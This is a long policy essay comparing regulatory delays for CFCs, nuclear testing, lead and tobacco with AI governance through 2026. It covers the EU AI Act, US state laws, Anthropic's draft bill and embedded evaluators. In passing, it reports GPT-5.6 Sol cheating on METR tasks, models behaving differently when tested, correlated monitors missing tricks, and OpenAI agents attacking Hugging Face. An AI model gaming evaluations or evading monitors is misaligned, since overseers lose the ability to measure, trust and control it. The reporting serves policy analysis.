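*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the response of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. DuPont helped to pay for research, asked for a delay of two or three years, and promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat. Customers didn't wait for the research. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, other companies followed, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

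The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1983 it had cut the estimate to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Honest research can reduce the pressure for regulation when it makes a danger look smaller, even if the findings later prove too optimistic.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists argued about its cause, but it alarmed the public. The following year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. DuPont announced its support for international limits that September. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. According to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026),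 the company decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether, days after an international panel had reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica.

Historians disagree about why governments restricted CFCs. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) gives a leading role to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who informed governments and manufacturers and helped them write their policies. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a poor business, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would pay that price only if governments restricted CFCs, but they could afford it because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

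Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the Montreal Protocol by its value to the United States. American officials expected the health benefits to exceed the costs by so much that the country would gain even if it made the cuts alone. He also credits American companies' work on substitutes, citing Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations. In terms of the two-company game described earlier, the United States preferred to hold back whatever the others did, so it didn't need to trust them. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries could also afford to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries, because likely substitutes made the ban cheap compared with its benefits.

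*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that governments don't always follow a country's total costs and benefits. A small group with a lot to lose can defeat a policy that helps everyone else a little. That makes DuPont's change of mind more important, because a company like DuPont could have led the opposition.

Profit can't fully explain that change. By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes, and CFCs were already barely profitable. Yet when American regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise a lobby against them. By 1986 it knew about the ozone hole and had its own scientists' results, and an official in its CFC division believed that strict American regulation was coming anyway. Expecting limits at home gave DuPont a reason to want them for its foreign competitors too. DuPont had the most to lose from regulation,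 but once the science made regulation likely, the substitutes made it easier for the company to accept.

### Explosions that looked like earthquakes

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive dust on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found fallout in milk far from any test site, and public pressure for a test ban grew. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would sign a ban and cheat.

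In 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether violations of a nuclear test ban could be detected. They agreed on a network of about 170 stations on land and ten ships. Tests in the air would be fairly easy to detect because they scatter radioactive material. Underground tests would be harder to identify because a small one shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. The experts thought the network could identify most underground explosions above about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, as long as inspectors could visit the site of any suspicious tremor.

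They had good measurements from only one underground explosion. That October, new American tests produced weaker signals than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions of a given size. American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavity. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using science to escape an agreement. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

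The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. It did not ban underground tests, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

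Seismology influenced which tests the negotiators banned, but it is less clear that better seismology would have brought a complete ban in 1963. The difference between three inspections and seven seems to reflect a lack of trust more than a scientific problem, and powerful people on both sides wanted to keep testing. Governments later spent heavily on earthquake research, and detection improved greatly. In 1996 they agreed on a comprehensive treaty with a worldwide monitoring network, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has still not come into force. Science had solved much of the verification problem, but countries that wanted to keep the option of testing could still refuse.

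### Lead and cigarettes

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Three years later it poisoned workers at a New Jersey refinery, killing five. At a government conference in 1925, several public health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the general public. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban but wanted the government to keep studying the question.

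For the next forty years, the industry paid for most of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and that anyone who wanted a ban should first show that the public had been hurt. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this, estimating that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

America's Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, ordered the first reductions in leaded petrol's lead content in 1973. New cars also began to need unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to control other pollutants. National health surveys found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. In 1985 the agency ordered a further cut of about 90%.

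DuPont made both CFCs and the lead additive for petrol. It stood to gain a new business selling substitutes for CFCs, but refiners could replace lead with alcohol or by refining their petrol further, which offered the additive's makers nothing comparable. Whether a substitute weakens opposition to regulation seems to depend partly on who would sell it.

Cigarette makers had even less to gain from a replacement. British and American researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954 the American companies placed advertisements that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. One of them, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy in a 1969 internal memo: "Doubt is our product." Congress required warning labels in 1965 and ended broadcast advertising in 1971, but it didn't give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over cigarettes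 until 2009.

Even so, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009. The evidence persuaded many smokers to quit and many other people never to start, and it helped campaigners win higher cigarette taxes and local bans on smoking indoors. People could act on the warning themselves, which they can't do about lead in the air or a dangerous AI model that somebody else releases.

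### Comparing the delays

| Case | Early evidence | First rule | Stronger rule | Years from evidence to stronger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboats | 1836 | 1838 | 1852 | 16 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (American aerosols) | 1987 | 13 |
| Nuclear tests in the open air | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 |
| Leaded petrol in America | 1925 | 1973 | 1985 | 60 |
| Cigarettes in America | 1950 | 1965 | 2009 | 59 |

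These figures depend heavily on which dates count. The Montreal Protocol took two years if the count starts at the discovery of the ozone hole. The delay for lead shrinks to 20 years if the evidence begins with Patterson's work in 1965, and the delay for tobacco shrinks to 21 if the broadcasting ban counts as the stronger rule. The delay for steamboats grows to 36 years if the count starts at the first deadly explosion in 1816. The slow cases probably were slower, but by less than the last column suggests. All of these cases are also famous ones, chosen because they turned out well or badly, so they can't show how long regulation usually takes.

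Four conditions might explain the differences. Regulators may act sooner when they can measure the hazard, when industry has an affordable substitute or safeguard, when there are few producers, and when some authority can enforce a rule.

| Case | Measurable hazard | Affordable substitute or safeguard | Few producers | Authority able to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Yes, by testing boilers | Yes | No | Only from 1852 |
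| CFCs | Disputed until the mid-1980s | Nearly ready by 1986 | Yes | Yes, through national governments |
| Open-air nuclear tests | Yes | Yes, underground tests | Yes | No, but each side could watch the other |
| Underground nuclear tests in 1963 | Only large ones | No | Yes | No |
| Leaded petrol before 1970 | Poorly | Yes, at some cost | Yes | Hardly any |
| Cigarettes before 2009 | Yes, from the 1950s | No, for addicted smokers | Yes | Limited |

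The number of producers doesn't explain why regulation came faster in some fields than in others. Having few producers probably makes a rule easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier for the industry to organise a lobby. A handful of companies made lead additives and cigarettes, and their small number helped them jointly fund efforts to cast doubt on the harms. Steamboats had many owners, but inspectors could stop each boat at the dock.

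Enforcement fits the record best. Steamboat explosions fell below their trend only when inspectors could stop a boat from sailing, and lead began to disappear from petrol soon after the United States had an agency with the legal power to order its removal. This is partly true by definition, since nobody would call a rule effective if no one could enforce it. It still matters for the argument about research, because the Franklin Institute's reports had been available for about fifteen years before Congress created a real inspectorate.

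There are too few cases to work out how much each condition contributes, and the conditions also affect one another. DuPont worked seriously on substitutes only once it expected a rule, and the prospect of substitutes then made a stricter rule easier to pass.

Technical research can help most with measurement. The Geneva experts told governments which tests they could ban with confidence, and the blood surveys gave regulators a result that the lead industry found hard to explain away. Research can also produce substitutes, although a company may leave them in the laboratory until it needs them, as DuPont did. It can't reduce the number of producers or give an inspector the power to stop a boat, but it can show lawmakers that such a power would be useful. When the *Moselle* exploded, a report with recommendations already existed, which seems to have helped, though Congress took fourteen more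 years to follow the advice properly.

### How far AI resembles a boiler

Leveson compared steam engines with software decades before today's AI models, and some of the differences she described are greater now. Engineers traditionally learn from accidents and write the lessons into standards, which she called a very slow way to build up knowledge. She warned that when computers control dangerous systems, even a few accidents might be disastrous. If governments took as long to regulate AI as they took to regulate CFCs, a rule prompted by evidence from 2026 would arrive in 2039. Standards that require a particular technique also fall behind as the technology changes, and manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than the standard requires. Leveson therefore preferred general criteria, applied by engineers who are competent and personally responsible.

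Regulators have also trusted techniques that nobody had properly tested. In one of Leveson's examples, aircraft makers had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the answer. If each of three versions fails independently once in a thousand cases, two or more will fail together about three times in a million. But if half of each version's failures come from a misunderstanding that all the teams share, the majority will be wrong at least 500 times in a million. Experiments have cast doubt on whether the versions fail independently. An AI company that relies on several monitors should worry about the same problem, since models with similar training may miss the same trick.

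Software is also harder to inspect than a physical product. Under the Act of 1852, makers had to stamp boiler iron with its quality, and a boiler worked the same way whether or not an inspector was testing it. Somebody can copy an AI model's weights in secret, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The large computing clusters for training AI are easier to find and count, so regulators may do better to start with them.

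Disagreement about the hazard may be the most serious difference. By 1838 everybody knew that boilers killed people, and the argument was about causes and remedies. AI has already caused visible harm, but experts disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe far larger than anything on record. CFCs before 1985 are a closer comparison. Christie quotes a description of the 1978 scientific consensus that CFCs were a "potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger". The ozone hole then gave governments evidence of a measurable loss while the ozone layer could still recover. Smaller AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, could have a similar effect if they come first and reveal the weakness that would cause a larger disaster, but nobody knows whether they will.

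## How quickly have governments acted on evidence about AI?

Governments began writing rules for AI much earlier in its history than they did for boilers or leaded petrol. The European Commission proposed a general AI law in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the Commission could not enforce the law's rules for the most capable models until August 2026, and by December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

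### Why laws arrive late

The Collingridge dilemma is that people learn a technology's effects only once it has become hard to change. It is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who in 1980 advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

Lawyers describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated the problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army is cutting down his forest.

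Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem need different remedies. Passing laws faster wouldn't resolve the dilemma, because legislators still wouldn't know what to prohibit. A perfect forecast of AI's effects would help with that, but they would still need time to hold hearings, negotiate and vote.

The International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" is about what officials should do while evidence of a risk is still incomplete. The report's first edition, in January 2025, described two partial solutions. Governments can set up early-warning systems and choose in advance which safeguards new evidence of a risk will trigger. Or they can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. This requirement would delay a release when the model's safety is uncertain, whereas most existing law allows the release and leaves regulation to wait for more evidence.

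### What the pandemic suggested

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) used the response to covid-19 to ask whether governments would cope if AI improved gradually. Many people had assumed gradual progress would be safer than a sudden jump, because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that covid-19 had offered the same three advantages and that most governments had wasted them.

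Earlier outbreaks such as SARS had taught some useful lessons, but they didn't carry over well to covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Krakovna thought the failure to take cheap precautions against a familiar kind of danger was a bad sign for AI, which is less familiar.

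Rohin Shah replied that the comparison was too gloomy. He expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems grew stronger, so people could learn from failures in weak systems and prevent them in powerful ones. He also said that most institutions had acted on covid-19 within about two months, which was too slow for a virus, but he expected decisions about AI to be spread over several years. He thought, however, that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments hurry. Shah had also argued that the pandemic brought many new problems, but he conceded after objections that governments had failed at familiar ones too.

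Another commenter expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, and so hard to dismiss. Krakovna answered that people could see the effects of today's AI and still not believe that much more powerful systems were coming. For example, someone with a kitchen robot might reason that it had never tried to take over the world. Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than Krakovna, predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that dangerous systems would easily find human allies to block a response.

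Events in 2026 support parts of each view. AI did become obvious to the public. In an exit poll at November's American elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Congress took longer than Shah's two months. More than four months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Congress hadn't passed a law in response.

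Krakovna later added, more hopefully, that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may get better with practice at handling familiar kinds of warnings. But practice doesn't always help. Britain delayed its lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because politicians didn't want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew early lockdowns worked better.

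### Europe starts early and finishes late

The European Union's AI Act shows both the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI by its use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants. It had few provisions for general-purpose models that can write essays, software and medical advice. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to add rules for such models to a bill already halfway through the legislative process. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

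The EU AI Act's bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026, five years and four months after it proposed the Act.

The high-risk duties were due to start the same day. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. The EU has moved the main group to December 2027, and the group covering AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, to August 2028.

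Missing standards are a technical problem, so faster research and standard-writing might have avoided some of this delay. But in July 2025 dozens of European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and some would probably have wanted one even if the standards had been finished. The postponement matters less than it seems for dangers from frontier developers, because it didn't cover the duties on general-purpose models.

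### American states move first

California acted faster. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to study the subject. They reported in June 2025, lawmakers wrote some of their recommendations into a new bill, and Newsom signed it that September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state approve or reject a model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

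Other states have struggled to pass or keep strong AI laws. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill then died in the Senate. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on giving people notice. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

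Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a shorter freeze proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced a version of their draft in July as the FRONTIER Act.

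Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most and might drive some services out of particular states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of laws that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so. The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, since the federal bill applies only to developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, which few small businesses can afford.

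The quickest national agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, had no legal force. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It promises internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposals, says he warned that the public could be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments.

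### A bill that would limit stop orders

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

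The controversy was mostly about how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the bill, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to persuade a judge.

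Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists further obstacles. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and take it to one particular court in Washington. The government would need to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it. Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify as imminent.

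That uncertainty shows how hard it would be for researchers to provide the evidence the draft would require. They can sometimes show that a model can do something dangerous, but they can rarely predict when the harm will occur. If a judge demanded a date, the government would be in the position of Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that *Challenger* would fail. Better evidence would be especially valuable under such a law, but even quite good evidence could be useless.

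The leaked draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of what California, New York and Illinois have passed. Its critics disagree about whether one clause would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks it would. Wiblin suspects that was the aim, but points out that the text never connects the clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power to suspend models as the draft stands.

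An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had been arguing for them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

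The best argument for involving a court is that officials can abuse a power to stop models. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models at once, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). Anthropic has other opponents in the administration, and Wiblin understands why it doesn't want to give them more discretion.

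Requiring a judge's order is a sensible protection against a hostile official, but the draft has no protection against an official who does nothing. Only the Commerce Secretary can use this procedure to ask the judge for an order, and a Secretary who is friendly with a reckless company or doesn't believe in the danger could choose not to. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the protection for companies without relying on one official to act.

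### Where the proposals stand

Anthropic soon admitted that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 30 November Amodei set out new principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

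The new principles answer some of the criticism. In the October draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and critics feared they would compete to offer companies the easiest audit. InfoCom reports that Amodei now wants government bodies or licensed outsiders to do the testing, and federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also reads him as opposing broad preemption. But nobody can tell how hard it would be to get a stop order until somebody turns these principles into the text of a law.

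The FRONTIER Act is changing in the same direction. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws remain in force. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban superintelligent AI.

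A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill the old one hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass many bills but short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

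METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. This "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026. So the horizon grew more than 250-fold while the EU was turning its political agreement of December 2023 into enforceable rules.

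This growth rate is uncertain. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months, depending on the period, and other groups have recently estimated around four. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during several delays if it kept doubling every seven or four months.

| Delay | Length | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling |
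|---|---|---|---|
| California's law, from signature to start | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| New York's law, from signature to start | 12 months | 3 times | 8 times |
| EU postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 5 times | 16 times |
| Proposed federal freeze on state laws | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

The last row is unreliable as a forecast because it extends the trend far beyond what METR can measure. The tasks also come mostly from software work, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. But the table helps explain why Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

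Some laws remain useful longer than others as AI changes quickly. California's requirement to publish a safety framework works equally well whether a model's time horizon is an hour or a month. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could soon be outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing. An agency with the authority to correct such a threshold could do so in a few months. Hashim criticises Anthropic's October draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so that only Congress could strengthen the rules.

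### Did evidence make anyone act sooner?

California is probably the clearest case of a government acting quickly on expert evidence. Governor Newsom rejected one bill, received a report from the state's experts nine months later, and signed another bill within four months of that. The report left some scientific questions open, but it gave Newsom, who had doubted the first bill, a set of measures he could defend. The new bill was also weaker, which must have helped. In September 2026, he convened another panel of experts to propose safety requirements.

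Government testing has had less effect on legislation. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and companies have let it test models before release. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but its September 2026 list of AI plans still included no such bill. The institute can warn a developer that a model is dangerous early enough for the warning to be useful, but it has no legal power to stop the release, so the decision stays with the company that wants to launch the model.

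After the Hugging Face attack, American lawmakers produced proposals quickly. By September, a bipartisan group of senators was discussing giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. Congress then left for its pre-election break without advancing the proposal. In November, more than two dozen House members joined a new caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate incidents as they happen and brief their colleagues.

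The incidents seem to have affected the revision of the FRONTIER Act rather than the original bill. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June and introduced the bill on 23 July, only two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The revision was easier because a bill was already written, much as the Franklin Institute's recommendations were ready when the *Moselle* exploded. The approaching election and warnings from companies' own staff also added pressure for these changes, so the separate effect of the incidents is hard to estimate.

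International responses have mostly produced more talks. On 25 September, about two months after the attack, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for exchanging information about AI incidents. The announcement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is to set up the channel, and neither gave up anything it wanted to build.

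The United Nations works more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI to summarise the evidence without prescribing policies, with its first report due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. On 23 November 2026, the Business Standard reports, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, which he wants within a year. Even if governments meet that deadline, the framework will come more than two years after they agreed to create the panel, and they will still have to implement it. There is little sign so far that the panel has made governments act faster.

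### Which delays can research shorten?

Ignorance, procedure and opposition can each hold up a rule, and research helps with them to very different degrees.

The missing European standards are the best example of a delay caused by ignorance. Companies couldn't follow a rule about accuracy or robustness until somebody decided how to measure those properties. Evaluators and standards bodies can shorten this kind of delay directly, and their work will often be useful in more than one country.

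Procedure takes time even when everyone understands the danger. Congress takes breaks, bills lapse, courts hear both sides, and companies need notice before a duty starts. Some of this procedure is worth having, since the June order against Anthropic shows how quickly an administration can act when it skips most of it, and how easily a company can suspect the administration's motives. Researchers can't make a legislature meet more often, but they can have tests and draft rules ready for the few weeks when lawmakers are paying attention.

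Opposition is the hardest obstacle to overcome with evidence. The White House called Utah's bill "unfixable", so a better test is unlikely to change its position. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and no discovery about AI would change that motive. Evidence can still persuade voters, who can replace officials who oppose action. Fiefia unseated a state senator in a primary four months after the White House letter, though many issues affect how people vote in a primary.

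Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country needs 12 months to learn how to measure a danger, then 14 months to complete its procedures and 10 to overcome opposition. The rule would arrive after 36 months. Research that halved the first step would save six months, or a sixth of the total.

Now suppose lawmakers begin at once, before the test exists, and give an agency the power to adopt tests as they become available. The first rule arrives after 24 months, and faster research wouldn't bring it forward, because the research happens while lawmakers debate. But when the next danger appears, the agency already has its powers and can issue a rule in 12 months, or in six if researchers work twice as fast.

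## Which technical tools constrain companies and their leaders directly?

Most technical safety research is about changing how AI systems behave, but some produces tools for checking the people who build them. Outsiders can test a model, review a company's argument that the model is safe, or measure how much computing power went into it. Engineers can also try to build models that refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. Company leaders may not want any of these checks, so it matters who can require them.

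### Testing from outside

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Alignment evaluations test whether it follows its instructions even when breaking them would help it finish a task. Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4.

These tests do find faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how an American government testing centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The weaknesses looked harmless at first because of other protections, but the testers got past those protections in about half of their attempts. OpenAI had agreed to the testing voluntarily.

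Measuring a model's full ability is harder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more than 100 coding tasks. The model broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. If a law had required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 40 hours, nobody could have determined whether it applied to this model.

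Tests of a finished product can also miss what happens inside the company. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that developers had run models internally without much safety testing and with some safeguards off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought the published evaluations might not represent how the models were used. An outside tester who sees only the public model can't check this, and a company can refuse access to anything else.

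### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to a stronger arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company continuously, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

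Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators at an AI company get similar access but lack the supervisors' legal powers. Even with those powers, bank supervisors can act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, according to the Fed's own review.

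By the end of November, both companies had evaluators, but on very different terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, such as whether training encouraged a model to undermine its developer |
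| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, privileged legal material or some details of model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential material, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

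The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carried a Reuters report. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

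OpenAI's terms drew much more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial conversation. These details are in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is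 suing OpenAI.)

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For anyone worried about reckless leaders, this is probably the most important gap. Checking compliance was the first job on Amodei's list. The assessors may learn little about OpenAI's management, even if they learn a lot about its models. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the groups are credible.

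An earlier trial suggests that such visits are useful. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August, who found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. The company said it had since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

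Both companies chose their own evaluators. A leader who regrets inviting them can narrow the next agreement or decline to renew it. The evaluators can tell the public, which would embarrass the company, but they can't force it to restore their access.

### Making the company argue its case

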